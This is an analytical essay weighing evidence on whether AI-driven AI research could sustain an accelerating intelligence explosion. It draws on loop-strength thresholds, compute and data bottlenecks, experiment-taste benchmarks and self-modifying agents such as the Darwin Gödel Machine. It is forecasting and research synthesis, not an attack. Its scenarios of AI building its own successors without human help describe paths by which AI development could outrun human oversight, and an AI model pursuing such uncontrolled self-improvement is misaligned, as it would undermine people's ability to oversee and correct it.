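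Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for the loop to sustain itself, but that efficiency is close enough to the threshold to fall on either side. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations that drew the unknown quantities at random from their plausible ranges. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor. The 49% comes from one model, given the historical record, and should not be read as the odds of an intelligence explosion. As the example of ten doublings shows, acceleration that only just sustains itself may not look dramatic.

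### The threshold of 15% per index point

Assuming that AI does all the research makes the algebra simple, but in 2026 people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort as a whole. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1.

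They assume the first is one. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling the training compute raises a model's score by about seven points. They treat better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, so a year in which algorithmic efficiency triples also adds about seven points.

With a return of one, efficiency will triple again just as quickly only if research effort also triples. A gain of seven index points therefore has to triple research effort, so the threshold is about 15% more effort per point as a continuous rate, or nearly 17% when compounded point by point. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

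Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration. Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI sped engineers up at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff thought it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

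The conclusion holds only if the return is close to one. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the observed 9%. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18%. The paper describes its calibration as very rough, and its most useful result may be a list of what companies would have to publish to improve that calibration, starting with how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research spending.

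### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

Going from 9% to 15% would take a loop about 1.7 times as strong. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites the same model but says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam, a technologist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, expects AI to keep improving very fast without an explosion.

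If the threshold stays at 15%, Naam's range means that each index point now adds only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The 9% falls that far if we replace the staff's own estimate of their uplift with a more sceptical one and account for labour being only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues mention the need for both corrections.

For the second correction, Greenblatt uses a formula much like Cotra's that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out:

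software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under this formula, a fourfold labour uplift with no extra compute multiplies research effort by only about 2.1, which lowers the figure from 9% per point to 5%. The sceptical estimates of uplift lower it further, to about 3% with Kwa's central figure of 2.5 and to 1.6% with Greenblatt's 1.6. The loop would then have to be between five and nearly ten times as strong to sustain itself, which is Naam's range.

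Naam may have reached that conclusion differently, since the argument also draws on data from OpenAI that, in Smith's summary, show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. But the model also gives Naam's answer if we assume that AI helped researchers much less than they thought, which was a reasonable belief for the spring of 2026.

Naam also argues, in the essay published in September, that there was no sign of acceleration. That argument has held up less well, because METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled.

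### What the November figures change

By then the reported uplift was also much higher. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve for the company's best internal model, and Cotra's calculation from METR's findings gave about ten. Replacing four with twelve in the September calculation gives 15.5% per index point, which would mean the loop had just become self-sustaining.

That calculation wrongly treats labour as the only input to research. It also divides the gain by sixteen points, although the internal model was presumably stronger than Opus 4.8. The next table corrects both mistakes by using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour and assuming that the internal model scored ten points higher than Opus 4.8.

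| Labour uplift | Gain per point if labour were everything | Gain per point after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 4, over 16 points | 9% | 5% |
| 12, over 16 points | 16% | 9% |
| 12, over 26 points | 10% | 5% |
| From 4 to 12, over the last 10 points | 11% | 6% |

The last row is the most relevant because it describes what recent improvements have added. At 6% per point, the loop would have about 40% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. The rise from four to twelve would meet the 15% threshold only if it came from an improvement of four points or fewer.

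Several of these inputs are uncertain. The staff polls are informal, and a point on Anthropic's internal index may not equal a point on the public one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight is also a third, the last row falls to under 4%. But if the tenfold estimate of annual efficiency growth is right, 6% is almost enough to sustain the loop. The loop was most likely well short of sustaining itself in late 2026, but the uncertainty in the return alone is large enough to overturn that conclusion.

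The doubled pace of progress is compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself, because such a loop can still multiply progress that has another source. Suppose new staff and chips bring a 1% gain in efficiency, and the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. The better algorithms then lead to a further gain of 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Algorithms then improve twice as fast as they would from staff and chips alone, for as long as staff and chips keep growing. If they stop growing, progress slows down. At 40% of the required strength, the loop eventually multiplies progress by about 1.7.

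METR's finding therefore doesn't show that we have passed the threshold, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout. Nor does Mowshowitz's observation that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop the acceleration. A company can hide diminishing returns for years by adding outside inputs, as chip makers did.

In an essay on Anthropic, Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers faster, each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the rate of software progress takes more than a sevenfold uplift if only labour increases, but only a threefold increase in both labour and research compute if they grow together. After allowing for this, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, not 80%. METR did rule out faster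 growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the company could settle the question by publishing the actual figures.

### Reasons the loop could strengthen or fade

An average over sixteen or twenty-six index points can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out that the loop will sustain itself soon. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the company found those models much more valuable than before. The increase also undermines the calibration, which assumes steady growth, because research effort may now be growing far faster than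 threefold a year.

Smith quotes a stronger version of the argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI will improve just as abruptly at AI research because, as in mathematics, people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. If he is right, the gain per index point could jump well past 15% with little warning. AI research is harder to check than a proof, but much of the routine work on efficiency fits Patel's description.

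Several weak loops can also add up to a strong one. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) analysed networks of such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the analysis to AI companies. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more training compute, more data, and more chips to run experiments and AI researchers. Their condition for acceleration adds the strengths of these economic channels to the strength of the research loop, so a system with a research loop at 0.4 could still accelerate if the economic channels contributed more than 0.6. This would differ from the event that worries Yudkowsky, because compute would no longer be fixed and the acceleration would have to wait for customers to pay and factories to deliver chips.

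A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and they show how this leads to spurts of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing the compute for that process to a hundredth of its original level makes training almost twice as efficient. Reducing it to a thousandth adds almost nothing more, because the other process now uses nearly all the compute. Some algorithms are also near a natural limit. For example, a low-level program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. During such a spurt, a company would correctly measure a self-sustaining acceleration but would be wrong to assume that it will continue.

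### Why infinity requires a shrinking generation time

If the return stays above one, efficiency in Jones's equation becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord's main contribution is to show that this result depends on the equation's unrealistic assumption that every improvement feeds back into research at once. In reality, an AI system has to produce the improvement and someone has to build it into the next system before it can help. Ord calls the time one trip around this loop takes the generation time.

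Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times, summed over infinitely many rounds, come to a finite total. The first condition is easy to meet, since even gains that shrink from round to round can add up without limit. The second is demanding, because the generation time has to fall towards zero quickly.

Chalmers takes from Yudkowsky a series in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This series meets both conditions. Ord finds the same series in an earlier paper, published in 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI.

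Rounds can keep getting shorter without infinitely many of them fitting into a finite time. Suppose the first round takes twelve months, the second half as long, the third a third as long, and so on. The time per round falls towards zero, but ten rounds take almost three years, a hundred take just over five, and a thousand take seven and a half. The total grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit, so only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and capability at that date is finite however much each round adds.

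Any minimum generation time also rules out infinity, and Ord thinks there is bound to be one. Loops in AI research run at very different speeds. A system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months to yield gains and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so they soon stop helping unless the slower ones keep pace. In the earlier example with a return of 1.2, the sixth doubling takes less than three months. If a company needs three months to train a new model, the smooth equation no longer describes its progress by that point, long before the sixty months are up.

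Ord therefore expects any intelligence explosion to go through phases. Progress starts at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can manage. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a steady but much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit could be the best possible intelligence or something much lower, such as the most that neural networks or the available data allow.

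The theorem also implies that a few years of observations cannot establish whether growth will reach infinity in a finite time, because that depends on the entire future course of growth. Ord gives the example of an AI whose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, capability remains finite at every date, although many people would expect the curve to become vertical.

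The loop can still be fast. Even when the generation time is fixed, the doubling time of capability can shrink towards zero, because each round can bring more than one doubling. If every round takes three months and the first four multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, capability grows more than a thousandfold in a year without approaching infinity. Ord adds that growth need not accelerate to be dangerous, since a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

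## Checking what could slow or stop the loop

A self-improvement loop that looks strong enough in theory can still stall, because research may have a bottleneck, meaning an input that AI labour can't replace. Simple arithmetic shows how much a bottleneck can matter.

Suppose AI makes 90% of research work instant and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A project that took a hundred days now takes ten, so research goes ten times faster. Faster AI can't raise that figure, because AI's share of the work already takes no time. If AI does only half of the work, research can at most double its speed. More generally, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people did, then

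speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

An AI that did 90% of the work ten times as fast, rather than instantly, would speed up research just over fivefold.

The limit on the speedup depends mostly on the last few tasks to be automated. Automating 95% of tasks instead of 90% raises the limit from tenfold to twentyfold, and automating 99% raises it to a hundredfold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli therefore lets the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as AI improves. A task that sceptics show AI can't do is a real limit, but only until AI learns to do it.

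The arithmetic also assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, a team can often use more of one input to get by with less of another. If chips are scarce, researchers can spend more time choosing which experiments to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra compute. When it is well above one, labour can largely replace compute.

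The next table shows how much total research effort grows when AI multiplies labour and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

The row for 0.5 gives the same answer as counting days when AI does half of the work. An elasticity below one puts a ceiling on effort, however much labour AI supplies, and the ceiling disappears at one or above. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) combines these points in a model of research in any field, from cancer drugs to software. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones whose equation describes research getting harder.) In the model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive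 it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Experimental compute

AI researchers with ten thousand ideas would still have to train models to find out which ones work, and those training runs would compete for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI already used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models.

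In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace this compute. They collected 27 observations of staff, pay, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If labour and compute substitute easily, companies should have shifted their spending towards compute. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, the amount of compute per researcher should have stayed the same whatever it cost.

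Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58 when they used raw compute, which implies that one can easily replace the other. But frontier models grew enormously over the same years, and so did the compute needed for an experiment on a model of nearly that size. When they instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

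The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, pay stays the same, and a company gives each researcher a hundred times as much compute. The company has moved strongly towards the cheaper input, which implies an elasticity of two. Now suppose that frontier models have also grown a hundredfold. Each researcher can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments as before, but each one costs ten times as much. The company hasn't cut back on experiments at all, which implies an elasticity of zero.

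We can't tell from the data which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The high estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated chip prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which is just low enough to create a ceiling.

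Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below one, algorithms could improve explosively on fixed compute only if a fixed team of human researchers could also have produced an explosion unaided. They find that implausible, and the evidence that ideas get harder to find supports their view.

The best reply is that researchers rarely need to test an idea at full size. If a trial at a thousandth of the frontier scale predicts the full-sized result, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. A constant saving wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion, but a growing one could. If AI got steadily better at extrapolating from small trials, the bottleneck would ease without new chips.

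How far this can go depends on how much structure the space of possible designs has. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) contrasts two cases. If each design's quality is an independent random draw, thinking can't help, and progress depends entirely on how many designs people can test. If the designs have a hidden structure, a few results reveal a lot about the rest, so a better thinker needs fewer tests. AI research has at least some of this structure, since developers routinely use small training runs to plan large ones.

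### Algorithms that pay off only in larger models

Small trials can mislead researchers if the best ideas show their value only at large scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its main calculation left out improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, because these seemed to have contributed little.

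In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at this scale. With rough estimates added for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

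Most of the missing gain came from two changes whose value grows with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, an early Transformer's advantage becomes 352-fold. The other change was a better division of compute between making a model larger and giving it more text, which multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7 at that scale. By this estimate, efficiency rose about 3,400-fold in total, and these two changes accounted for 88% of the doublings.

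This matters because a self-sustaining acceleration has to work with fixed compute. A company whose training runs never grew could have invented the Transformer but gained only a small part of its eventual benefit, and might not have noticed that it was important. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) discusses this danger. If algorithms progressed only half as fast with training compute held constant, the return to research would also halve, and a loop near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would fall well below it.

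The finding also makes the historical growth rate of algorithmic efficiency harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if successive modern models get larger but keep the same design, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at twofold. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything new.

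The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a frontier model. The LSTM might also have scaled better with better tuning. The study covers only the years up to 2023, before developers began making large gains from reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest that this may be because companies were building ever larger models and had no reason to search for algorithms suited to a fixed budget. If compute stopped growing, companies could research how to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is a reasonable reply, but nobody has shown that such research would produce nearly as much progress.

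### Data

Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms may come from better data. The blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues this, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) accepts that it may be right. This matters for the loop because data can run out in a way that ideas about network design may not. Once a company has found most of the useful text on the internet, filtering it again helps less.

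Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the argument on small models. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole internet and used a trained filter to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

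The ratio probably exaggerates the importance of data at the frontier. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Much of the work on recipes also went into keeping large training runs from breaking down, which brings no benefit in a small run. Their test also covers only pretraining, while many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. Millidge saw signs by 2025 that new algorithms were starting to contribute more than in the previous few years.

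Even if data drove past progress, AI might be good at improving the data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that many of the past improvements came from trying different filters and seeing which produced the best model. Automated researchers could do much of that.

Getting good data becomes harder once AI passes human level. Companies now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, or by having AI rebuild software that people wrote. Neither method provides examples of work better than any human's. Forethought calls this the human-quality ceiling, and also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer because people have written millions of pages and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about the new design, and the AI may be worse at using it than at using the Transformer.

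Forethought replies that these problems would slow the loop without preventing acceleration. Suppose three successive advances would have taken twelve, six and three months, but poorer data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take eighteen, nine and four and a half months, so each would still take half as long as the one before. AI could also produce data beyond the human level by thinking for longer, or by setting itself problems whose answers it can check.

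The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the handicap is the same each time. Good data might become harder to make as AI moves further beyond what people have done. If the delays were 50%, 200% and 500%, the same three advances would each take eighteen months, and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap but has no measurements from AI above human level, because that situation has not arisen. It also concedes that a lack of data could delay automating AI research, since few records exist of how good researchers choose what to do.

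### Judgement about what to try

A loop that runs without people needs AI that can decide which experiments are worth the compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this ability. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code, so a model gains little from being a better programmer. The tested model gets forty hours of computing on a single chip for each of eight problems, which include selecting training data and training a language model.

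Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems under the same limits, without AI advice on their experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

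The result matters for the shortage of experimental compute, because a researcher who needs half as many hours on a chip to reach a result benefits as much as one whose chip is twice as fast. At least on small problems, better judgement can therefore replace some compute. More thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the uncertainty range included no gain.

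They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments without running them. The best models closed about half the gap between a crude guess that repeats the previous score and the most accurate prediction that random variation would allow. This is evidence for the structured landscape that Cunningham describes, because nobody could predict independent random draws.

However, the quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models quickly became better at matching an expert's results, but only gradually better at surpassing them.

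The problems in TasteVal also come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that somebody would score their work. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems. The lower figure also understates how the model compares with people, because the experts did not attempt the harder version. The best experts repeated a run early on to see how much scores varied by luck, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this.

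None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known methods. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so this result isn't strong evidence that AI can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something and get better results from it.

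TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on. Anthropic has a separate test, called TASTE, that comes closer to this. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Its model Fable 5 reached 60% at its highest effort, where guessing would give 50%. The test measures agreement with experts and doesn't measure whose choices would have led to better research. Still, humans seem likely to remain useful for longer in choosing problems than in designing experiments, where the best model already outperforms the experts in TasteVal.

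### Easy gains running out

An agent may make fast progress on a problem and then stop because it has found everything within its reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree. If the robot can reach a share *λ* of the apples, then

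apples remaining = *λ* × e^(−human effort − robot effort) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−human effort),

where each effort is the amount of work multiplied by the speed of picking. If *λ* is 0.4, a robot working alone soon strips the lower branches and leaves 60% of the apples, however long it keeps going. A person then continues at the same proportional rate as before. The robot has brought one jump in progress and no lasting change in its speed.

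Most models of AI research predict something different, because they assume better AI makes every researcher permanently faster or adds researchers. In the apple-picking model, running the same agent twice doesn't double the benefit. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated in spring 2026 that an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a person would in a week to a month before the agent reached its limit.

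AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in 2025, shows that speeding up one part of AI training can have little effect on the total time. It uses Gemini models to write programs, tests them and builds on the best. It made an important piece of the code that trains Gemini 23% faster, and so helped improve the process that produces its own models. But total training time fell by only about 1%, which implies that the piece took up about 5% of that time, the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

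Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, got a larger gain on a smaller problem by leaving an agent to improve the code for training a small language model. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not ground-breaking research. Many were adjustments to existing settings.

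A public contest to train a model of that kind as fast as possible lets us compare AI systems with people. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method that came out of the contest and is now used in several large models, cut the time by 21% on its own. Cunningham and Shetty examined two contributions from AI systems, each of which cut the time by about 1%. The code was already highly optimised by then, so the comparison is a little unfair to the AI systems. METR later let agents spend more on the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. From interviews with contestants, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about $2,500 of human labour, but people's progress did not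 slow as quickly.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, comes closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a program that rewrites itself. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions and keeps a collection of them to build on. Over 80 rounds, it raised its score on a standard set of programming problems from 20% to 50%. However, it changed only the tools and instructions around a language model, not the model itself. A loop of this kind can make better use of a model's existing abilities, but at some point it needs a better model to keep improving.

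These examples show that a single generation of agents runs into diminishing returns, but not that a series of generations will, because each new model may solve harder problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had solved about fifty problems from a well-known list and left some six hundred untouched. Later in 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. In Jaffe and Sherburn's forty-hour tests, 21% of runs by the older model GPT-5 were still improving after thirty hours, compared with 43% of runs by Fable 5.1.

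The apple-picking model therefore allows a self-sustaining loop if enough improvements remain at the right levels of difficulty. The improvements that one model finds must raise the next model's reach by more than the previous increase. If we measure reach by METR's time horizon, each doubling must lead to more than one further doubling in the next generation. Nobody knows how many improvements of medium difficulty remain, so using up the easy ones quickly doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself.

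### Chips, power and money

More chips would ease several of these bottlenecks by allowing more experiments and larger models. The training compute of leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, and investors still supply most of the money. A company that spent $20 billion on compute one year and doubled its spending annually would need $640 billion five years later. Growth in compute will eventually have to slow unless AI earns enough to pay for it.

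Chips also need buildings and electricity, and local opposition can block both. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. Even so, the world's stock of AI chips was still growing more than threefold a year.

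A company that can't get new chips can still improve its algorithms on the chips it has. A shortage would mainly weaken the slower loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more compute. Its effect on algorithmic research depends on how much compute that research needs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains need ever larger training runs, a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too. If AI can learn enough from small experiments, a burst of progress lasting several months could be over before the shortage mattered.

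### What a doubled pace rules out

Some of these objections predict that extra AI labour should already be achieving very little, and METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace tests that prediction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three stages to work out what the finding implies:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort.
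3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson thinks the evidence for the growth in labour is much stronger than before, because a moderate improvement in AI greatly increased the work it could do. Experimental compute matters at the next stage, where labour has to turn into research effort. On the strictest version of the compute objection, research can go only as fast as its slowest-growing input, so extra labour would make almost no difference while compute grew at its old rate. Davidson argues that a doubled pace rules this out.

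The earlier table shows that, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour can at most double research effort. If algorithms had supplied half of AI progress and compute the other half, doubling the algorithmic half would raise the overall pace to 1.5 times its original rate. METR's central estimate of 2 times exceeds that limit, but the low end of its range, 1.3 times, does not. So the finding is strong evidence against a complete bottleneck and weaker evidence against one that is tight but incomplete.

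The argument also requires that labour caused the speed-up. Davidson assumes that compute growth had not accelerated. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the doubled pace is weaker evidence that labour can speed up progress without more chips. Davidson responds to a different doubt, that reinforcement learning made progress easier, by arguing that research effort must then be producing more capable AI than expected, which strengthens the last stage of the loop instead. But this would help the loop only while the gains from reinforcement learning lasted, and they may already be running out.

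The compute objection survives in the versions Davidson always found most plausible, in which the bottleneck appears later. If compute has a weight of only 20% in research effort, again with an elasticity of 0.5, six times as much labour triples research effort and doubles the overall pace, which fits METR's estimate. Yet even unlimited labour could raise effort only fivefold and the pace threefold. A company on this path would see rapid acceleration at first and no sign of the ceiling until it came close. Algorithms that need larger training runs could produce a similar delay, although METR's researchers mentioned no bottleneck that they could foresee. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable, and that fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times as fast even without further acceleration.

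## Finding out what evidence would count against the claim

If a bottleneck stays hidden until a company nearly reaches it, sceptics can respond to any acceleration by saying that the bottleneck has yet to appear. People who expect an intelligence explosion can likewise respond to any slow year by saying that the explosion has yet to begin. If we always accept both answers, nobody can test the claim.

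### Why the claim looks untestable

The claim that AI will one day improve itself explosively includes no date, so a year without an explosion doesn't refute it. Researchers also don't agree on which measure would show an explosion. If benchmark scores rise slowly, a believer can say that accelerating curves start out nearly flat, and if they rise quickly, that the explosion has begun. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025, describes a similar disagreement. Some people see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

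Mathematical work on the self-improvement loop seems to make the claim even harder to test. Ord shows that a few years of measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that a loop can become strong enough to amplify its own gains before anyone could see an acceleration, so the lack of a visible acceleration early on would do little to refute the claim.

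This is a good objection to an undated forecast of an intelligence explosion. It is much weaker against the claims that AI helps with research or has sped up progress, since people can measure both now. Even the bigger claims become testable when somebody adds a date. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's Jack Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. If none can by then, that won't prove Clark wrong, because he allowed a 40% chance of it, but people who gave a 10% chance will deserve more trust.

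Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates a prediction of "powerful AI" by Anthropic, Clark's employer, precisely enough for events to prove it false, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted the steps on the way, which would have let people test the forecast before its deadline.

### How the choice of scale changes the result

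A dated prediction still needs a scale, because whether progress is accelerating can depend on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of chess, where each gain of 400 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every two years, its rating rises at a steady rate while its odds of winning grow exponentially.

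| Year | Elo points gained | Odds of winning | Share of games won, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's rating rises linearly and its odds of winning rise exponentially, while its share of games won has almost stopped rising. All three columns describe the same games, so whether chess programs are "accelerating" depends on which column is used.

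Forecasters make mistakes when they misread a benchmark's scale. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says some of his forecasts were too slow partly because he had misjudged the size of benchmark gains. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like one from 10% to 12%. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled has the same weakness, since it depends on how the index spaces its points.

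METR's time horizon is a risky measure for a different reason. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. That time goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100%, which is an achievement but not explosive progress. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

Some measures largely avoid the problem. Researchers can measure generation time in months, however they define intelligence, and Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report it, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency in units of compute, where half has a clear meaning, but they still have to choose which ability to hold fixed and at what model size.

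The strength of the loop, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, also doesn't depend on the scale used to score capabilities. If Epoch AI doubled every score on its index, tripling algorithmic efficiency would add about 14 points instead of seven, but each point would add half as much to research effort. The two changes cancel, so the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't change.

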